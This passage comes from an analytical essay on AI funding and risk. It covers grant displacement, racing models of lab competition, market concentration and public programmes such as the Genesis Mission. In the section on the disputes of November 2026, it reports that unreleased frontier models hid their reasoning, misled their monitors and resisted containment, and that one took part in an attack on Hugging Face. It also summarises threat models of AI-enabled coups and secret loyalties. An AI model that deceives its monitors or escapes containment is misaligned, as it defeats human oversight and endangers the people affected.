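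In a hypothetical example, a government gives scientists $10 billion for scientific tools. Some engineers and investors move from general AI to the funded projects, and spending on general AI falls by $0.5 billion, or five cents for each dollar granted. But the scientists spend only $8 billion of their grants on the tools. They spend the other $2 billion on general models, which write their code, read papers and operate the new tools. General AI therefore gains a net $1.5 billion.

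The effect on risk is then 8*s* + 1.5*g*, where *s* and *g* are again the changes in risk from additional spending on tools and on general AI, now measured per billion dollars. In the table, *g* stays at 3 and *s* takes two values.

| Case | Change in risk | If tools add danger (*s* = 1) | If tools protect (*s* = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion displaced, no purchases of general models | 10*s* − 0.5*g* | +8.5 | −11.5 |
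| $0.5 billion displaced, $2 billion of purchases | 8*s* + 1.5*g* | +12.5 | −3.5 |
| $5 billion displaced, $2 billion of purchases | 8*s* − 3*g* | −1 | −17 |

In the second row, protective tools still lower risk, but the purchases cancel more than two thirds of the benefit. If *g* exceeded about 5.3, the grant would raise risk even though every tool it paid for was protective.

Part of what a customer pays covers the chips and electricity used to answer their questions, so a purchase leaves less for development than an investment of the same size. If running the models used up 80% of the $2 billion, the companies would have $0.4 billion left for developing new ones, slightly less than the grant had displaced. But higher sales can persuade investors to put in more money. If each dollar of sales drew in another dollar of capital, the companies would have much more than the grant had displaced,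 even with such thin margins.

Spillover can also occur without any purchase. Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, is building autonomous laboratories to collect results that published papers leave out, including failures, and uses those results to improve its models. DeepTech reports that Periodic Labs raised $300 million in its first round. If a public grant paid for similar measurements and they were published, they would help anyone training a narrow model, and OpenAI could train on them too.

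To estimate displacement, an economist would need to know what would have happened without the grant. The economist could compare projects that narrowly won funding with projects that narrowly lost, looking at where the engineers from each group went to work and what the projects' other backers did with their money. For venture capital, the economist could use the investors' own budgets. Thrive Capital and MGX, for example, took part in Isomorphic's November round and have also invested in OpenAI. They may have funded Isomorphic with money they would otherwise have put into general AI, or with money from clients who wanted to invest in medicine. Displacement could easily be higher for such investors than for a government that pays for laboratory equipment.

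The purchases are easier to measure. Grant holders keep accounts, and a funder could ask them to report what they pay for general models. The companies also know who their customers are. Much of the information is therefore already in private records, but somebody would have to collect and combine them.

Claude's protein project provides a rough check on whether a fifth, the share in the invented grant, is realistic. Horsman reports that the project used 12,500 hours on H100 chips, worth about $31,000 at $2.50 an hour, and estimates that laboratory tests cost at least another $100,000. The fee for Claude would have had to be about $33,000 to make up a fifth of the total. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day, and a team using it at that rate would reach $33,000 in 14 days. A fifth is therefore plausible for a project that relies heavily on agents, but probably too high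 for a programme that spends most of its money on instruments or clinical trials.

### Who pays for scientific models?

Money may also flow from general AI to science. If profits from assistants paid for scientific models, investing in assistants would indirectly support science, and cutting investment in general AI would also reduce funding for science. Alphabet is the obvious company to examine, because it helped to create Isomorphic and owns Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold.

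Revenue from general-purpose assistants did not fund the development of AlphaFold 2 or the launch of Isomorphic. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and Isomorphic began the same year, more than a year before ChatGPT came out and created a large market for assistants. At the time, Alphabet earned most of its money from advertising, much of it alongside Google's search results. AlphaFold shows that a rich technology company can fund scientific research for years and give away the results, but it doesn't show that revenue from assistants will fund similar work.

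Isomorphic also relies less on Alphabet than it once did. Two venture capital firms, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, led its $5 billion round. Alphabet and its funds GV and CapitalG invested again, but Isomorphic did not say how much each contributed. If outside investors provide more of Isomorphic's funding, its future will depend less on Alphabet's other businesses.

Within a single company, general AI may take resources from science. Demis Hassabis runs both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic, and a researcher who could improve a protein model could often improve Gemini instead. Computing power is less of a constraint, since AlphaFold 2 needed little of it. A boom in assistants could therefore give Alphabet more money for science but make it harder to keep talented researchers working on it.

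OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to buy biotechnology companies. Dogum writes that Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a startup applying AI to biology, in April 2026 for a reported $400 million in stock. In October, Anthropic disclosed that it had bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on muscular dystrophy, whose projects became Anthropic's first drug programmes. OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio the same month for an undisclosed price.

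The Coefficient deal was worth about 0.4% of what Anthropic raised in the first half of the year. Anthropic paid in stock, whose value came from what investors thought a general-purpose lab was worth, so in that sense general AI financed a science company. The purchases also suggest that the labs need biological expertise their models lack, which would fit with the two kinds of AI being complements. But a company may also buy specialists to compete with other specialists, and Anthropic now develops drugs while selling its models to drug companies.

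These deals do little for narrow tools. According to Dogum, Anthropic wants to build infrastructure that lets agents participate more directly in experiments, and OpenAI wants agents that connect scientific findings with decisions about developing drugs. An investor who bought Anthropic's shares to support science would mostly be paying for general agents, and the small part of the money that reached biology would help build AI scientists.

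## Are a few rich firms safer than many competitors?

OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026. If investors had divided that money among twenty labs, all building general-purpose assistants, general AI would have received the same share of investment, but the danger might have been different. In most economic models of AI races, more competitors bring more risk. Those models deal mainly with an accident that ruins everyone, and they leave out what a few companies could do with a technology nobody else has.

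### Why general AI favours large firms

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra studied the market for large language models in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). Training a model costs a great deal, but each additional answer costs little, so the company with the most customers can spread its training cost over the most answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $2 billion to train and one cent per answer to run. A company that sells 100 billion answers pays an average of three cents for each, while a rival that sells 10 billion pays 21 cents.

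Generality strengthens this effect because the owner of one model can recover its training cost from lawyers, programmers and shops. Korinek and Vipra saw fierce competition among the leading developers but thought these cost advantages could leave fewer firms later. They also worried about companies that control several stages of the business, such as cloud computing, models and the software built on them.

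Narrow scientific tools are far cheaper to train than general-purpose assistants. Evo 2's single training run cost roughly $4 million, which a charity or a medium-sized drug company could pay. Capital is therefore concentrated partly because general models cost so much to train. If an investor divided the same money equally among twenty general labs, each would have to pay for its own training with a twentieth of the budget, and customers might soon abandon all but the best few.

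### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

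A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

The simplest case to solve is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Beating a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because the prize has value only if the AI works, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more likely to fail by *ε*, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when gain and cost are equal:

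*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

With *n* teams, the chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. When *e* and *μ* are both 1, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster and twenty have a 95% chance. Halving the hostility, *e*, lowers the chance for five teams from 80% to 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved two cases in which teams know more. The table shows the results of their formulas for *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2.

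| What teams know about capability | 2 teams | 5 teams | 20 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% | 90% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 90% |

Knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team can see when cutting corners will help it win. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and it goes just fast enough to discourage the team in second place. Its safety level equals its lead divided by *e*. With *e* at 1, a lead of 0.8 gives an 80% chance of success, and a lead of 0.3 gives a 30% chance. Teams in third place and below don't affect the leader's choice of speed, but extra teams add danger on average because they make it more likely that the second-place team is close behind.

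Adding teams can occasionally reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take most of the risks, and adding teams makes a weak one less likely to win. With *e* at 1 and *μ* at 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five. It rises to 52% for twenty, because even the strongest teams give up safety when they face so many rivals.

### Splitting the money or adding to it

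When the number of AI labs grows from two to twenty, the labs may be splitting the same money or bringing in new money. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the first case. In the model, firms draw on a fixed pool of resources and divide their spending between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. When more firms share the pool, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

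When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) had warned that companies might cut safety until winning was barely worthwhile, but in the newer model they can go past that point.

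The same critical number determines whether extra money makes AGI safer or more dangerous once it arrives. More money always brings AGI sooner, but with few firms it can also make the outcome safer, because each firm can afford both speed and safety. The risk from another dollar for general AI, *g*, could therefore be negative in an industry of two labs and positive in one of twenty, even if all the labs used identical technology. Taking money from two leading labs to fund science would delay AGI, but the labs might then build it less carefully.

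Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studied the second case, in which every new lab brings its own computing power. A lab in his model slows down only if another month of delay would lower the total hazard by more than a threshold:

threshold = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The first term grows with *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the damage. The second grows with *N* because each lab has more rivals from whom it could take the winner's share. With Gan's numbers, the threshold is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four.

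In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. A rule that set the same pace for three labs would lower their 75% to 6% and lengthen the most dangerous stage of development from 18 months to 69 months. Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and fitted the model to it, so none of these figures is a forecast. If the chance without the rule is 25% instead, the rule lowers it by 21 percentage points rather than 69. In both versions, the rule matters more than the number of labs, since three coordinated labs are much safer than two that race.

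### Watching and trusting rivals

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and cannot react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, object that the model leaves out whether rivals can see each other and coordinate over time. In their model, each of two firms advances until it decides to stop for good, and the danger depends on how far the leader has gone. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too.

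If firms are slow to learn that another has stopped, they may keep racing until there is a disaster. Timely information about stopping therefore makes the race safer, whereas information about capability made it more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The argument also holds for more than two firms if they can all see each other, although in practice twenty labs would be harder to watch than two.

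Trust matters as much as visibility, because if each firm thinks it fairly likely that its rival will never stop, every equilibrium of the model ends in disaster. Concentration does not completely remove the danger, because the firms always go at least as far as a monopolist would.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down while safety research advances at a steady rate. In the more careful pattern, the leader moves a chosen distance ahead of what safety research can handle and then waits, while the other firm races the whole time. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a consistent result from an experiment with human players, who tended to develop unsafely when they were losing. That result came from exploratory analysis of a short game in which unsafe choices endangered only the player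 who made them. Still, both papers suggest that a lab struggling to catch up may be the most reckless, so a market with one clear leader is not necessarily safe.

### Inspection, safety budgets and access

A government can inspect six companies more easily than sixty. On 29 September 2026, six firms (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. An agreement among dozens of labs would probably have taken much longer. But the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the firms develop AI. Gan calculates that raising safety research from 5% to 25% of every lab's computing power would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, because the labs would also race harder.

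Rich firms can afford more safety work, such as Anthropic's search of its transcripts, but wealth doesn't ensure that a company will spend money this way. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave its failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in a year when it raised $20 billion and SpaceX became an owner. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, and said that letting a handful of firms decide in private what is safe for everyone is also a risk.

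A small number of firms can also control access more easily, because each additional lab raises the chance that one of them will publish a model that others have judged too dangerous to share. Yet openness could slow the race. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would choose the same pace as under a common rule. But in practice, labs publish late and leave out a great deal. The model also covers only catastrophes caused by a failure to control AI, not those caused by people misusing what the labs published.

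Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined, according to Fudenberg and Koh. A few firms could arrange a pause more easily than many, if competition law allowed it, but the group would have to include foreign labs. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in September because he did not believe China would join. If American and Chinese labs distrust each other that much, merging the American ones would give them little room to slow down.

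### Power, politics and shared failures

Seizing power in a country has usually required willing soldiers and officials. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need by doing the work of these people. They describe three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to the head of a company or government, AI systems with secret built-in loyalties, and a small group having abilities in areas such as hacking and strategy that nobody else could match.

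The last of these depends most directly on concentration. A plotter at one of ten labs with similar systems would face capable opposition, but a plotter at a lab with a year's lead might not. Davidson et al. recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions and auditing models for hidden loyalties. A large maker of scientific tools could also become powerful, for instance by controlling important drugs, but its protein models could not replace an army's officers.

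Relying on a few models also means that one fault can affect many users at once. This has already happened with security software. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines and hospitals around the world.

Whether twenty models would be safer than two depends on how far the harm from each failure spreads. Suppose each model independently has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If a fault harms only that model's users, the expected share of users harmed is 1% with either two models or twenty. But if users are divided equally among the models, each fault harms half of them with two models and only 5% with twenty, which leaves more people able to help. If any single fault could harm the whole world, as with an AI that escaped control, the chance of at least one fault rises from 2% with two models to 18% with twenty.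 Having many competitors therefore limits the damage from each ordinary breakdown but makes a global catastrophe more likely.

A market with many labs would lose much of its protection against shared failures if the labs copied one another, because their models would have similar faults. The labs might also compete more recklessly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies are more likely to rush unsafe products to market when their technologies are closely related.

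Large firms can also influence the rules meant to restrain them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (October 2026) discussed a leaked draft of an AI bill written by Anthropic. He judged it stronger in some ways than an existing proposal and weaker in others, and worried that it would override many state laws. A company's support for regulation need not be cynical. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms caught in a race can benefit from a rule that also slows their rivals. But a firm that helps write the rule has an incentive to choose one that suits its own products.

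Investors add pressure to grow. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's listing in November valued it at $1.5 trillion. At an illustrative twenty times earnings, the company would need profits of $75 billion a year to justify that price. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is delayed, widely spread or hard to trace. Shareholders would see the cost of postponing a release in the next quarter's results, but the accounts would never show an accident that the delay prevented.

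### The disputes of November 2026

Late in 2026, the two richest labs had trouble controlling their own models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that the strongest unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some models hid their reasoning or misled their monitors about it. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

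These sources are anonymous and may not be typical of the staff. If they are right, very large budgets have not ensured control. But both companies were holding back models, which is one of the claimed advantages of concentration. In a field of twenty labs with similar models, at least one might well have released its model to gain customers.

Withholding a model from release does not contain it. An unreleased OpenAI model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Some people in the industry want the leading companies to keep their most capable models internal permanently and sell only products built on them. That would make misuse by outsiders harder, but it would also create the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear, and it could give the companies' research agents a growing lead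 over everyone else's.

Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both labs, resigned from Anthropic in September, he said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Two companies were evidently enough to produce the behaviour that the racing models predict.

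The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself warns could escape human control. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including Aguirre and Tegmark, who want society to build controllable tools, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible.

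In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports the organisers' more specific charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, lobbied to weaken safety bills, and in February dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. Those commitments were part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets how much protection its models need as they become more capable.

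Anthropic holds that the race needs limits that apply to everyone. In September, Amodei called for companies to slow development so that safety research could catch up. He writes in his essay on policy that transparency laws and export controls on chips are not enough. The company also told Mills that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model in order to improve security.

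The models give some support to both sides. In Gan's model, if one of three labs slowed to the coordinated pace by itself, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That is only about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve, so Anthropic has good reason to ask for such a rule. But 18 percentage points is a large reduction for one company. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors likewise find that a believable promise by one firm to move cautiously can lead its rivals to slow down. Anthropic made such a promise harder to believe when it dropped its commitment.

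New labs have not slowed the leaders. Safe Superintelligence and Discovery Loop each raised more than $1 billion in the second half of 2026, yet METR found Anthropic's progress accelerating. That acceleration probably comes mostly from AI doing research work rather than from the new competition. The new labs may be too small to affect the race, since OpenAI's largest funding round of the year was 24 times the size of Safe Superintelligence's.

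Gan's model gives every lab equal computing power, but few startups come close to matching their rivals. In the public-information case of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader responds only to the team just behind it. Adding twenty small labs might therefore change the leaders' behaviour very little, while a single investment that brought the second-placed lab level with the first could make both more reckless.

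## Public money, data and computing for scientific tools

Governments that want more AI for science have mostly added money, data and computing for it without changing what is spent on general AI. President Trump launched the largest programme, the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025, and the US Department of Energy leads it. It aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. It funds agents as well as narrow scientific tools, and its partners include several frontier labs.

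### The Genesis Mission

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the department to build a shared platform for researchers. The platform is to combine supercomputers, federal datasets, models for individual scientific fields, and AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The plan therefore included both narrow tools and AI scientists from the start.

The order committed no money, as Zhang (2025) notes in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*. Some of the early funding came from a budget law of July 2025, which gave the department $150 million for scientific AI and gave its nuclear weapons agency another $115 million. In December the department announced awards of more than $320 million, some of them from programmes it had opened in 2024. The awards included $40 million for a cloud service to host data and models, and $30 million for a consortium to build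 "self-improving AI models".

The budget law also uses that phrase, for work that consists mainly of cleaning and preparing scientific data. But a Department of Energy presentation (2026) lists consortium teams for agents and AI self-improvement, as well as one for safety and security. Part of the rest of the $320 million went to 14 robotics and automation projects and 37 awards for datasets and models, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025).

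In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered another $293 million and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that the department planned Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000 and Phase II awards of $6 million to $15 million over three years. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 278 selections in July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. The largest is a $60 million nuclear energy project. By October the portfolio had grown to 297 projects.

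The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives a much bigger figure for commitments from more than 15 agencies, but these include datasets and research facilities as well as awards. Japan has also joined through what the Department of Energy calls a $1 billion partnership.

Future funding is uncertain. For 2027 the administration requested $1.2 billion for an office of AI and quantum computing, largely to support three supercomputers, and proposed taking the money from unspent hydrogen funds, according to Zhang (2026) in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for work related to the Genesis Mission.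 Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that funding was limiting its impact.

### Narrow tools and agents in the same portfolio

The Department of Energy's announcements of October and November 2026 describe nearly all of this work as "Super Intelligence", so the label does not distinguish a model that predicts enzyme structures from an agent that runs a particle accelerator. The table gives approximate classifications of six projects, based on short descriptions in the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) and Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects*.

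| Project | Kind of AI it supports |
|---|---|
| Expand a database of RNA structures fivefold | Data for narrow tools |
| Predict and design working enzymes | Narrow tools |
| Simulate a fusion device to improve its operation | Narrow tool |
| Manage underground geothermal reservoirs with several agents | Agents in one domain |
| Run and design particle accelerators autonomously | Narrow but highly autonomous |
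| Generate scientific hypotheses with several agents | Part of an AI scientist |

Even teams that build narrow tools will be able to use general models. The Department of Energy gives award winners access to agent frameworks and to models from industry partners. Its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the first partners, along with Periodic Labs and Prometheus.

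In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) valued partners' commitments at more than $800 million, including computing credits, access to models, expertise and some direct funding. By November the total was $2.5 billion, according to *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). That is about four times the department's first two rounds of funding combined. A credit may cost its donor much less than its list price, so the comparison may overstate the companies' contribution. Still, a scientist with free access to a general model has good reason to design a project around it.

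In return, companies in the consortium benefit from the department's data, expertise and infrastructure, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, a critique by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. For example, Reflection, which develops open general models, will supply models that the department can adapt to its own data, and will use the department's computing power as researchers work with the models, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

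The department is also developing its own agent. In August the Department of Energy (2026) began an initiative to produce open-weight models for science. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1*, one of these models, Genesis-Science-1, will learn to carry out computational research from plan to report. The laboratory and the company Arcee AI plan to train it on realistic problems, such as updating old Fortran code or continuing a half-finished set of simulations. This makes it much closer to an AI scientist than to AlphaFold.

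After a year, most of the mission's results are things that should help research later. The department has chosen projects, signed up partners, launched its platform and switched on Lux, the first of the new supercomputers. It is too early to judge the mission by its discoveries, because the department selected the first 278 projects only in July, and selection allowed negotiations to begin but did not guarantee funding.

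### Britain's strategy and Europe's RAISE pilot

The British government published its AI for Science Strategy in November 2025, with up to £137 million in funding and drug discovery as the first mission. Its most direct support for narrow tools is OpenBind, which measures how molecules attach to proteins. OpenBind began with up to £8 million and aims to produce about 20 times as much of this data as scientists had collected in the previous 50 years. Researchers can soak crystals of one well-studied protein in many different molecules, which is much cheaper than determining each structure from scratch.

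Britain also funds AI scientists through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that backs speculative research. The agency chose 12 projects to receive about £500,000 each over nine months. That is a small sum, but it funds the kind of autonomy that OpenBind avoids.

In the same month, the European Commission started the pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, with €107 million from the EU's research programme. RAISE is a virtual institute that brings together computing, data, researchers and funding from different countries. One half of its work applies AI to the sciences, and the other supports basic research on AI itself, including safe frontier models. The Commission separately planned €600 million to give researchers more computing power, which they could use to train a weather model or to run a general agent.

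Among these three programmes, the clearest example of funding narrow tools without also funding agents is a single project in the British one. None of the programmes as a whole requires the systems it funds to have low autonomy. A government that wanted to use science funding to reduce the risk of losing control of AI would have to allocate the same budgets differently.

### Natural law models and shared data

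The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a more focused target for public money, which it calls "natural law models". These are scientific models that learn from measurements or physics simulations and are meant to capture how a natural phenomenon works. IFP's examples include AlphaFold, Evo 2, the materials model MatterGen and Google DeepMind's weather model GenCast. Such a model may learn only a useful approximation rather than a finished theory, and IFP warns that some learn invalid approximations.

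IFP distinguishes between surrogate models, such as AlphaFold, which predict one kind of data from another, and generative models, such as Evo 2, which propose new things. A funder worried about misuse might therefore look more closely at generative models, though people could also misuse a surrogate that predicts toxicity.

Such models need data, computing power and people who understand both AI and the science. For many of these models, computing power is the easiest of the three to buy. IFP estimates that training GenCast cost about $10,000 and that Evo 2's final run would have cost about $10 million. The Evo 2 figure is higher than an estimate based only on the number of operations, but it is still less than the average Phase II award under Genesis, which is about $13 million.

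Another advantage of data over computing is that any number of teams can use the same dataset. If 20 teams split $10 million of computing time equally, each gets $500,000 worth and can use it only once, but all 20 can use the whole of a dataset that cost $10 million to collect. When the Protein Data Bank was founded in 1971, nobody could have planned for AlphaFold's developers to use it decades later.

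The best way to obtain data depends on what is missing:

- **The data exists but is scattered.** Funders can pay for common formats, a shared archive and staff to maintain it.
- **Scientists know how to measure it but have not measured enough.** Automated laboratories can help when the experiments are repetitive.
- **No instrument can measure it yet.** Funders must pay for new tools first. IFP gives the example of following many kinds of molecule through a living cell over time.

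More data will not help much if something else is limiting progress. Simulations have already given materials scientists long lists of possible new compounds, but making a single one can take years, and many specialists doubt that most of the listed compounds can be made.

Critics of narrow models argue that general models will eventually outperform them, because general methods have tended to win as computing became cheaper. IFP replies that the data will be useful either way, since developers could train a general model on it. That is a good argument for scientists, but less reassuring for anyone who wants to shift the balance away from general AI. The danger depends on the field. Better records of cloud formation would make an agent better at meteorology, while measurements of how mutations change a virus could make the agent more dangerous.

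### Public computing

The US National AI Research Resource provides computing to researchers who cannot afford enough of their own. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, started a pilot with other agencies and companies in January 2024. Researchers describe a project, reviewers assess it, and successful applicants receive time on a public supercomputer or credits for a commercial service. By late 2025 the pilot had supported hundreds of projects. A federal task force had estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

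This scheme supports whatever kind of AI applicants want to use, so a biologist could train a small protein model and a computer scientist could study a chatbot. Microsoft and Nvidia offered computing worth tens of millions of dollars, while OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for its models. Some of the work on general-purpose models is valuable for safety, because university researchers need access to large models to find their faults.

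Governments are also least likely to match industry in computing. IFP points out that companies have put more than $100 billion into new data centres, and suggests the Energy Department might do better to coordinate access and share risk than to compete. Nobody has a good estimate of how much computing natural law models need, so IFP recommends a survey before governments buy more.

### Prizes and purchase commitments

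A grant pays people to try, whereas a prize pays them only if they succeed. An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product at an agreed price if someone develops it to a set standard.

Suppose a government wants software that recognises dangerous DNA by what it does, even when the sequence is unfamiliar. A company would have to spend $40 million on development, with a one-in-four chance of success. If the software worked, the company could sell it for $60 million. The expected sales are therefore $15 million, so the company does not try. A prize of $100 million raises the payoff from success to $160 million and the expected payoff to $40 million, just enough to cover the cost.

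The government would have a one-in-four chance of paying the $100 million prize, so it would pay $25 million on average. A $25 million grant would close the same gap, so the prize is no cheaper, but officials would not have to guess which company can do the work. However, the company must find $40 million before it earns anything, which is much easier for a rich lab than for a university. Competition also makes a prize less attractive to each company. If four such companies competed, each would have about a 17% chance of winning, and the prize would have to be about $174 million.

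With a purchase commitment, the government could instead promise to pay $12 each for the screening of 10 million orders. If each screening costs $2 to run, the company again makes $100 million. But it earns the money only as DNA suppliers use the software, so it would earn much less if the program passed its tests and then produced too many false alarms.

Several governments and the Gates Foundation used a similar commitment of $1.5 billion to bring pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries, where they have since reached more than 150 million children. The vaccines were already at a late stage of development when the commitment began in 2009, so the scheme is better evidence that guaranteed demand can expand production than that it can lead to new inventions.

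AlphaFold became famous through a contest with no large cash prize. Teams predicted protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and independent judges compared the predictions with the measurements. Other fields could run similar contests with unpublished results fairly cheaply. The Genesis order allows agencies to hold prize competitions, and XPRIZE, a foundation that runs them, is one of the mission's partners.

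Prizes do not favour narrow tools unless their rules are written to do so. A general agent that designed the best enzyme would win an enzyme prize. A funder who wanted to support passive tools could require entrants to submit a model that returns designs and takes no actions, and to let judges run it on an isolated computer.

### How much can small sums do?

The Energy Department's first two rounds of Genesis funding came to about $613 million. OpenAI and Anthropic raised about 350 times as much in half a year. Public programmes on this scale can do little to change the overall division of money between general AI and scientific tools. IFP also found that most of the $613 million came from the department's regular budget rather than from new funding.

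But a small sum can matter a great deal to a particular field. The project that aims to expand the RNA database fivefold has a Phase II award, probably worth $15 million or less. Scientists have already determined many more structures for proteins than for RNA, so even $1 billion would add only a few per cent to the protein total. Public money helps most where little data exists and companies have no reason to collect it, so the venture totals are the wrong standard for judging such a grant.

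A harder objection to answer is that these programmes expand scientific AI without shrinking general AI. Laboratory measurements hardly compete with OpenAI for chips, and Genesis may help its partners that build general models by giving them data, expertise and new users. Displacement could even be hurting narrow tools, because cuts elsewhere may remove the science they depend on.

The 2027 budget request would cut funding for the Energy Department's Office of Science by 13% and close its Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility, which collects detailed observations of clouds and sunlight. Yet the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) lists a Genesis project that would use weather models in partnership with that facility. The request would also cut the NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion, Liu reports.

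In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis. Congress may also refuse the cuts. A House Appropriations Committee summary lists $8.525 billion for the Office of Science, including support for Genesis, which is $125 million more than the office received in 2026.

A tool that lowers risk by itself, so that *s* is negative, can be worth funding even if it doesn't reduce spending on general AI. The Genesis challenges include one plausible example, a plan to combine genetic, clinical and environmental data to detect biological threats early. But they also include autonomous laboratories and the use of agents to speed up the design of weapon components, so protection is clearly not the selection criterion for the whole programme.

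Purchases of general models weaken the case. If a grant holder spends a share *p* of the money on them and displacement is zero, the change in risk per dollar is

(1 − *p*)*s* + *pg*

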